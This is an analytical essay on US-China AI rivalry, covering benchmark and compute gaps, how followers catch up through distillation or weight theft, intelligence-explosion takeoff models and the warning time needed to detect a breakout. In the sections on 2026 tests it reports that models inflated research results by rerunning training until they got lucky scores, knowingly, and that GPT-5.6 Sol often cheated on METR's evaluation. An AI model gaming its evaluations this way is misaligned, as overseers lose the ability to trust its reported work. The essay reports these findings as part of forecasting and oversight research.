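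The warning matters here because people who think the first country could pull away usually cite an intelligence explosion as the reason. If the Party accepts that such an explosion could happen, it might later accept that conclusion too. So far, though, *Qiushi* has presented it as a danger to everyone, while American proponents also see it as a prize.

### Fearing an American victory

China's leaders could accept much of the belief and still see no point in racing. If the first country to build superhuman AI would dominate the rest, and the United States has far more computing power, the United States is the likely winner. Beijing's best response might then be to prevent a monopoly by spreading open models, promoting rules through the United Nations and staying close behind. China is doing roughly this, so it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether the government rejects the belief or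 accepts it and expects to lose.

China has reasons to fear an American superintelligence. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent had said losing AI to China would mean it was "all over". As Sheehan relayed the reasoning, a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and finds that nuclear specialists do too. But Chinese officials who hear the argument can apply it to the threat an American superintelligence would pose to China.

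American policy gives them further cause. Chinese visitors and hosts at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that their main grievance was now export controls and blacklists rather than tariffs. At the time, Chinese firms still trained their best models largely on Nvidia chips rented abroad. By late November, new American limits on overseas data centres and stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against copying of their models were delaying flagship Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

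This fear's effect on a deal can be calculated from the invented values used earlier: 100 for dominance, 50 for an equal deal, 0 for subordination and a deduction of 10 for racing. If China would win an open race only one time in five, racing is worth 10 to Beijing. If a secret head start would raise its chances to one in two, cheating is worth 50 when nobody notices and 10 when Washington does. Any chance of detection therefore makes cheating worse than an equal deal, so a Beijing that expected to lose would be an unusually reliable partner.

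Washington would be the reluctant side, because with an 80 per cent chance of winning it values an open race at 70 and would refuse a deal worth 50. It might sign one that left the United States ahead, worth 75 to Washington and 25 to Beijing, but Beijing would then have reason to cheat unless the chance of detection was above about 63 per cent. Washington would also have reason to cheat if a secret head start gave it a 98 per cent chance of winning, unless Beijing's chance of detecting the cheating was above 82 per cent.

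Fear could therefore lead Beijing to negotiate but still leave it unhappy with any terms Washington would accept. Beijing would probably see a simple freeze as locking in the American lead, and ask for relief from chip controls in return. When Graylin asked what China wanted from the United States, the most common request was to take Chinese firms off US restriction lists. Many of the people he met also doubted that Washington would honour an agreement.

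### How much outsiders can know

The public evidence suggests that China's leaders think AI is very important, want AGI eventually and do not plan as though the first country to reach it will win for good. This evidence is a better guide to their policy than to their private fears, because the Politburo debates in secret and official texts often use phrases vague enough to cover several views within the Party. *Wuhan's AI Development* warns that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese progress, so a secret project could go undetected.

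The leadership's view could also change quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese AI policy follows a cycle in which leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. A Chinese breakthrough or a sudden American leap might change their view again.

ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that if Beijing's view changed, the government or major investors would concentrate resources radically and their public tone would shift. The tone has shifted somewhat since then, and the state now owns part of DeepSeek. The clearest remaining sign would be one laboratory receiving a large share of the country's best chips. Satellite images can show a data centre big enough to hold them, but not whose model is training inside.

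## How far China trails the United States, and whether a follower can keep up

The winner-take-all belief is wrong if followers can keep up, and Yu Xiaohui thinks Chinese firms often can. If he is right, China is a fast follower, a developer that stays close behind the leader by copying, distilling or re-deriving its advances. Test scores are one way to check his claim, at least for today's AI.

### How testers measure the gap

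The most quoted figures are time lags. A tester counts back from the release of a follower's model to the first day on which a leader's model had scored at least as well. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days although neither model had changed. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

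The result depends on the release date used. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. If that counts as the release, the lag was only 52 days. Unreleased models matter more than the choice of date. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If an American company tested a model internally for four months before release and a Chinese company for one, the real gap would be three months wider than the measured one.

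The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many tests, which makes it harder to game than a single test. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, but that comparison only covers models through December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January.

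The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty based on which tasks each model solves. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier ones. Every 200 points of ability triple the odds of solving a given task. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

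On the tests that DeepSeek itself chose to report, the same model was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used private questions. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

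CAISI's figure also depends on its choice to give five subjects equal weight. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved 44 per cent of a private programming test, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.5, so a tester who gave mathematics more weight would have found a shorter lag. CAISI also belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates".

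Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, led American models at one task and trailed them far behind at another. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A week later, the British and American governments published test results showing that Kimi K3 was much worse than the best American models at attacking software, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best American models took full control of the target about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American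 models.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and estimated Kimi's overall hacking ability from a single set of tasks. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, may be even harder to judge. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, so the public version is weaker at hacking than what the company can build.

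Percentage scores can make a gap look smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Scores on one of CAISI's mathematics tests were also three points apart, 96 per cent against 99, but DeepSeek got four times as many questions wrong. A test cannot distinguish between models once most of them approach full marks, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, grouped its tests by period. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on that year's tests, close to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had already moved on to its first reasoning model, o1.

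A gap can also widen within weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its main index in October, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. By early December, after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

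| What the tester compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on CAISI's tests (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| The same, on tests DeepSeek reported (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Best open-weight and best closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
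| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models (Raschka) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| The same (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The rows measure different things, so they do not prove that the gap shrank steadily from seven months to three. The British institute's estimates for open models, reported by The Decoder, do suggest that it narrowed somewhat, from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to four to seven months by mid-2026. DeepSeek's own researchers thought in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind, according to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information (*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, 2026). That range is probably the best single guess for released models.

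### The gap in compute

China trails by much more in computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance to the United States and 15 per cent to China.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted its cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power its computers could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips would fill it. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

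The same backward-looking method works for data centres. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Huawei's Horinger site is more than two years behind. The largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling at the same pace, Horinger would have less than 3 per cent of it by then.

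Chips are China's main constraint. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and its best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total computing output is therefore roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030. Smuggling would not close the gap. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much of the specialised memory its chips need as China will make for it in 2028. China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States.

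Chinese laboratories have had more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also rent American chips abroad. According to Parekh, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and those chips were vital to training Kimi K3. That supply is now shrinking. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to get them. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

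Washington could also reverse the trend by exporting more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of its chips.

### How a follower catches up

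A follower can stay within a few months of the leader on benchmark scores with far less compute. It knows that something can be done, and often roughly how, so it wastes less compute on failed experiments.

Published research is the most accessible source of this knowledge. American laboratories now publish much less about their best models, but rivals can still learn from a product on sale which ideas work. OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1. DeepSeek still released its reasoning model, R1, only 130 days, by Raschka's count, after a closed model first reached the same score as R1. DeepSeek then described its method publicly. To stop rivals from learning this way completely, a leader would have to hide its results as well as its methods, which means not selling its best model.

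A more direct method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Decoder reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, that this was not the only explanation for their progress. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation against Moonshot, because a public model with safeguards refuses many requests for help with attacks, so a company training on its answers would learn least there. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

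American companies can make distillation harder without leaving the market. Chinese researchers say that since September 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models have hidden a statistical fingerprint in their text and given weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In DeepSeek's internal discussions in October, researchers estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. If they are right, copying answers saves Chinese laboratories three to six months, and without it they could still stay about nine months behind. The estimate predates the November rule on rented chips, so it probably understates the combined effect of that rule and the loss of distillation.

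Open weights help other countries more than they help China. A company can download an open model and train it further, as Moonshot did with its own K3 to make K3.1 Pro. But the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, about three months further behind than Kimi, so a Chinese lab would gain little by starting from it. If a Chinese company took the overall lead and kept publishing its weights, the Americans would benefit. Any leader can stop followers from building on its model by keeping the weights private, as the leading American companies already do with their best models.

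Staff carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which expensive experiments failed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists espionage and people returning to China among the ways American work reaches Chinese models. Companies can limit what each employee knows, though this hinders their own research somewhat. Governments have less precise tools, and some would backfire. An American visa ban, for example, would send Chinese researchers home with what they know. Researchers can also leave the field. According to Parekh, one researcher at a leading Chinese firm said after the November restrictions that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training altogether.

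Stealing a model's weights would close the gap in a day, since the thief would have the finished model without training anything. Theft would still work if the leader stopped selling access, and a wider gap makes it more tempting. Good evidence about theft is scarce because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to publicise it. Stopping a capable intelligence service would take strict physical security and very few people with access, both of which slow research down. The stolen model would become outdated, though, and its new owner would need chips to run it and its own researchers to build the next one.

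Falling costs help every follower. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a given level of ability becomes 25 times cheaper in about 15 months. A country with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute could then use that ability as widely as the leader could at the start. Chinese laboratories are good at cutting these costs. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

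However, costs fall partly because of better chips, which China cannot freely buy, and partly because of methods the leader could keep secret. The leader's costs fall too, and it can use the savings to run more copies or train a stronger model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the result as "perpetual catch-up", in which open models make each task cheap to do while the best closed models move on to more valuable ones.

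### Whether a narrow gap refutes the belief

Since 2023, the United States has had far more money and chips than China, yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. This is evidence against the idea that money and chips are already enough to pull away. Yu overstates the opposite case, since no Chinese model had taken the overall lead on Epoch AI's index through December 2025.

The winner-take-all belief is about what happens after AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI. A three-month lag before then is weak evidence about whether the leader will later pull away, because such a lag is about equally likely either way. If self-improvement began first in one country, that country might reach the next stage before its rival had copied the last. The same lag in months would also become a wider gap in ability if progress sped up.

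A follower's methods work best when the leader sells its products. A company with AI that could improve itself might earn more by using it in private than by selling it, and a government might not allow the sale. Chinese laboratories would then have no new answers to distil and no product to study, and would have to rely on spies, returning staff and their own research. tilmanr and Schaeffer make a related distinction between capability that China develops at home and capability it derives from the United States. They want to know whether China would overtake American companies that agreed to slow down, which can't be determined from lag figures either. Chinese progress would slow along with American progress if most of it derives from the United States, but China could catch up during the slowdown if it develops most of its capability at home.

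Commercial success may also widen the gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could improve their models by training directly on user feedback, and argues that the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability. A company that can fund its next model from customer revenue has an advantage that rivals cannot gain by copying its current one.

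Having less compute could hold China back even if its models were equally good. A rival that stole the system behind Amodei's "country of geniuses" but had only a twenty-fifth of the compute could run 2 million copies instead of 50 million. Two million geniuses could still do a great deal, and 25 times as many researchers do not make 25 times as many discoveries. But if progress in AI research depended mostly on how many copies a country could run, the country with fewer chips would fall further and further behind, even if both started with the same model.

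Because of the compute gap, China would also have a much harder time recovering from an American head start than the United States would have recovering from a Chinese one. If self-improvement started in China, the United States would still have more chips, and could hope to catch up by stealing the method or working it out independently.

If a country can follow closely, second place is worth keeping, as in the earlier example where first place is worth 60 and second place 40, and a deal then survives with much weaker inspection. Each way of keeping up that Washington closes off makes second place worth less to Beijing. The November restrictions will give an early indication of how much those ways of keeping up mattered. Existing data centres abroad need licences by about mid-February 2027. If Chinese models released later that year are nine months behind or more, much of China's closeness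 depended on American chips and answers from American models.

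## How fast AI could improve itself, and how much warning that leaves

Chinese models now trail American ones by a few months. That lag would matter far more if AI made several years' worth of progress in those months, and more still if neither government could see the other pulling ahead in time to respond. Both dangers depend on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

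### How the feedback loop works

The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In today's AI labs, this would happen through ordinary research. AI agents would write code, choose experiments and interpret the results. When they found a more efficient training method, the company would use it to train a more capable model on the same chips. The new model would then find the next method in less time.

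*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones. The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model, though a company can fine-tune a finished model much faster. In the second loop, AI also designs better chips, which factories need many months to produce in quantity. In the third, robots also build the chip factories, and each round takes years.

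Which country benefits most depends on the loop. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion in software alone to happen first in the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, and they think it could concentrate power in one country or even one company. If the explosion also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the power because they are part of the chip supply chain. China has its best chance in an explosion that needs new factories, mines and power stations, because it can expand its industry quickly. The United States would therefore have years to react to the kind of explosion China is most likely to lead, but China might have only months to react to a software explosion in the United States.

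### When the loop speeds up

Handing research over to AI gives progress a one-off push. It keeps accelerating afterwards only if each gain in research effort yields enough improvement to pay for the next, harder gain. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the growth model that economists have adapted to express this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research a given stock of chips can do, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. β is above 0, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

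Once AI does all the research, labour equals the stock of chips, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if the exponent on *A* is greater than 1, which happens whenever λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, so doubling times shrink if doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency.

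Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50 per cent, rising to about 75 per cent if AI also designs the chips. These odds do not account for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

How much warning there would be depends heavily on where in that range the true value lies. Suppose λ is 0.6, an invented figure. At the central estimate of 1.2, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, so efficiency has to double ten times before the doubling time halves. At 3.6, each doubling takes 26 per cent less time, and after ten of them progress is 20 times as fast. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last, so progress slows instead of exploding. Much of the danger at the central estimate would therefore come from the initial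 speed-up, when a company replaces a few thousand human researchers with far more AI ones.

Ord adds a limit that this equation misses. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, each of which takes a period he calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only so many steps fit in a year, and progress that year stays finite however large each step is. He expects such a minimum because training takes time even with excellent researchers. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and level off as the improvements run out. Bostrom once took seriously a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now consider that very unlikely, and say that even aggressive assumptions imply a takeoff lasting months.

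While AI was improving itself, it would be hard to tell whether growth was going to explode. Ord argues that measurements over a short period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because the outcome depends on how the returns to research behave as capability keeps rising. An estimate of 1.2, made from past data and close to the borderline, only weakly supports confident predictions in either direction.

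In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest cases against the idea, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires very fast growth to continue for a long time. Such growth is usually hard to sustain, he says, because good ideas become harder to find, physical resources run short, and a lack of one input, such as chips for experiments, can hold up everything else. He also argues that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, for example, exponentially faster machines have brought only steady gains in rating.

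The chess example is the weakest of these because chess ratings are logarithmic. As Ord explains, a program whose rating rises steadily is multiplying its odds of beating a fixed opponent, so its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. The growth model already includes a parameter, β, for ideas getting harder to find, and the dispute is over its size. Davidson and colleagues cite historical data showing that each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, despite the growing difficulty. They expect a smaller gain when only the thinking is automated.

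Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly, and the staff moved to the remaining three-quarters, research would go only a third faster. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work. This calculation assumes that every kind of work is needed in fixed proportions, which is too strict, but it explains why laboratories can automate a great deal before their output changes much.

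### What the 2026 tests found

Experiments are the most discussed bottleneck because they use chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether good judgement could get more research out of a limited supply of chips. It used eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of 24 human experts tried each task with the same AI coder and chip time, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

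Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the multiples varied greatly between tasks. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

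Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Over a year, the efficiency trend would multiply ability by 16 and the score trend by 1.8. Newer models reach a given result much sooner, but their final results are improving no faster than before. An explosion needs both kinds of progress, because a laboratory that only reproduces known results more quickly will soon run out of them.

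None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented method, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent a method either; 20 per cent tuned known methods, 72 per cent combined them, and 8 per cent modified one. These results therefore don't show a clear gap between AI and people, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method.

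The tasks were also easier than real research because each came with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Another way to save chips is to predict an experiment's result without running it. Models' predictions are now halfway between a crude guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would not get 90 per cent of the way until October 2030.

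In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new way of improving a partly trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. It then compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for how much it slowed training, or 35 per cent on a generous reading. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

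Both models also exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical training until they got a lucky score, and their transcripts included statements that this would inflate the scores. A company that has to check every result by hand loses much of the time that automation saves. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They had probably seen that method in their training data, so the test measured their ability to carry out an idea more than their ability to come up with one.

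This test covers a single invention, and a different paper might have been easier or harder to match. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with research published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but were much worse at naming the specific approaches that people went on to use.

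Laboratories use AI for a growing share of their own research. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company measured the first of these. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from July staff records. Claude studied how people did each task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, where "led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

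The rise in six months is striking even if the level is off by a good deal. A model may grade similar models generously, and the share of tasks is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. In OpenAI's example of a model leading a task, reported by The Decoder, a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a loosely worded prompt, and it carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, choosing the settings and the chips itself.

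These results suggest that AI is well into the stage where it speeds up research that people direct, but has not reached the stage where it could replace them. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into an existing forecasting model, its estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would set off an explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at tasks with a clear score, run on one chip, will carry over to research that uses many thousands of chips and has no clear score. The Epoch AI result gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

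### What a lag in months would be worth

Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's rate. A six-month lag would then equal five years of progress at today's rate.

When the leader reached the faster pace, its rival would be half a year of ordinary progress behind. The rival would reach the same point six months later and speed up too, but by then the leader would be five years of ordinary progress ahead. The gap would then stay constant if both kept the same pace. If the rival had fewer chips and managed only four times today's pace, it would fall behind by another six years of ordinary progress every year.

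Five years of AI progress can be measured in jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues count a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which combines more chips with better methods, as one such jump. They use an estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so five years of growth equals about 1.7 jumps. If only the methods speed up, as they would in a software explosion, the relevant growth rate is about threefold a year, and five years of growth equals about 0.8 of a jump.

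Software also has limits. Davidson and colleagues guess that it could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching them. Software now improves about threefold a year. If it instead made ten years of progress at today's rate every year, the leader would reach the limits in two and a half years, and a rival six months behind would reach them six months later. As in the earlier example of monthly doubling, the leader would have to use its lead during the fast phase.

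### Warning time

Warning time is the time between the first detectable sign that a rival is breaking out and the point at which its lead is decisive. To respond successfully, a government has to do three things within it. Its intelligence services must detect the sign and recognise it for what it is, its leaders must decide what to do, and the response itself must take effect. A deal is safe from a sudden breakout only if

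warning time > detection + decision + response

Suppose a rival's lead takes 12 months to become decisive. If detection takes three months, the decision two and the response six, the government needs 11 months and has one to spare. If the rival progresses twice as fast, the lead becomes decisive after six months and the response comes five months too late. Even 10 per cent faster progress would eliminate the one-month margin.

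Response usually takes longest, since it may mean restarting a halted programme, moving chips or building a coalition for sanctions. Faster AI research does not speed up these steps, although a government with good AI might save some time. Preparing the response in advance therefore helps more than improving intelligence. In the example, a government that cut its response from six months to one would still need to save time elsewhere to cope with the faster rival, because detection, decision and response would together take exactly six months.

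Warning time also determines how hard it is to meet the 80 per cent detection threshold in the earlier worked example. If decision and response take eight months and the lead becomes decisive after 12, the other side must notice the cheating within four months. To reach 80 per cent in that time, inspectors would need about a 33 per cent chance of catching the violation each month. If the lead became decisive after ten months, they would need 55 per cent. If it became decisive in less than eight months, even immediate detection would leave too little time to respond.

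Negotiators have designed an agreement around this idea before. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United States and its partners sought to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from an estimated two or three months to at least a year. They could calculate breakout time from the number and type of centrifuges and the size of the uranium stockpile, so they limited both.

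The calculation worked because physics fixed the quantities. Engineers know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and enriching one batch does not make a centrifuge enrich the next one faster. Nobody knows how much capability makes an AI lead decisive, and AI that improves AI speeds up its own development. The one-year target for Iran also included some slack, because Iran would still have had to build a working weapon from the uranium. And a single Iranian bomb would not have prevented the United States from responding afterwards, whereas the winner-take-all belief holds that a decisive AI lead would. A one-year target for AI would be harder to calculate than Iran's and would leave less room for error.

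### What outsiders could see

Some signs of a breakout would be visible from abroad, and others only from inside the company.

| Possible sign | Who could see it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip purchases | Suppliers, customs officials, intelligence services | A project that uses chips the company already has |
| New buildings and power use | Satellites, electricity companies | What the chips are doing |
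| Scores of released models | Anyone | Stronger models kept for internal use |
| Share of research led by AI | The company and anyone it lets in | The same share at companies that publish nothing |
| Generation time | The company | Its true length, which release dates only hint at |
| A new training method | Researchers on the project, or a spy | |

The slowest kinds of intelligence explosion would be the easiest to detect. One that depended on new chip factories would give ample warning, because factories take years to build and can't be hidden. A software explosion could happen on chips a company already owned, without increasing its power use. The company might move chips from serving customers to its own research, and customers might notice higher prices or tighter usage limits, but an ordinary chip shortage would have the same effects.

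Internal use would therefore be the most valuable thing to watch. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report how long each new generation takes, which would at least show how often a rival could take a large step. Twelve months of warning covers four generations if each takes three months, and 17 if each takes three weeks.

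Even direct access to a model does not guarantee a clear measure of its abilities. METR (2026), an American group that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with direct access to the model and its unedited reasoning. It tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated. According to R&D World, counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it could still give a rough answer to the most important question, concluding that the model could not fully automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest review of public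 models, also found that by November the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

A foreign government would usually have much less evidence than METR did. It would have to judge from purchases, power use and rumour whether a rival was breaking out, and the less time it had, the weaker the evidence it would have to act on. A faster takeoff would therefore lead to more false alarms and more missed breakouts.

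### Whether a fast approach would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is the main danger. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she writes that a long, murky approach to AGI is riskier than a fast one that rivals can watch. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another because neither can tell defence from preparation for attack. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles, which can be counted, because it sits in private code, data and computers. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances each side has to misjudge the other and strike or escalate out of fear. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

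She also thinks AGI could reduce the danger once it arrived. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, see how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions, and avoid steps the other side would misunderstand. Rivals would need some common ways of testing and reporting forecasts, but they would not have to share one system.

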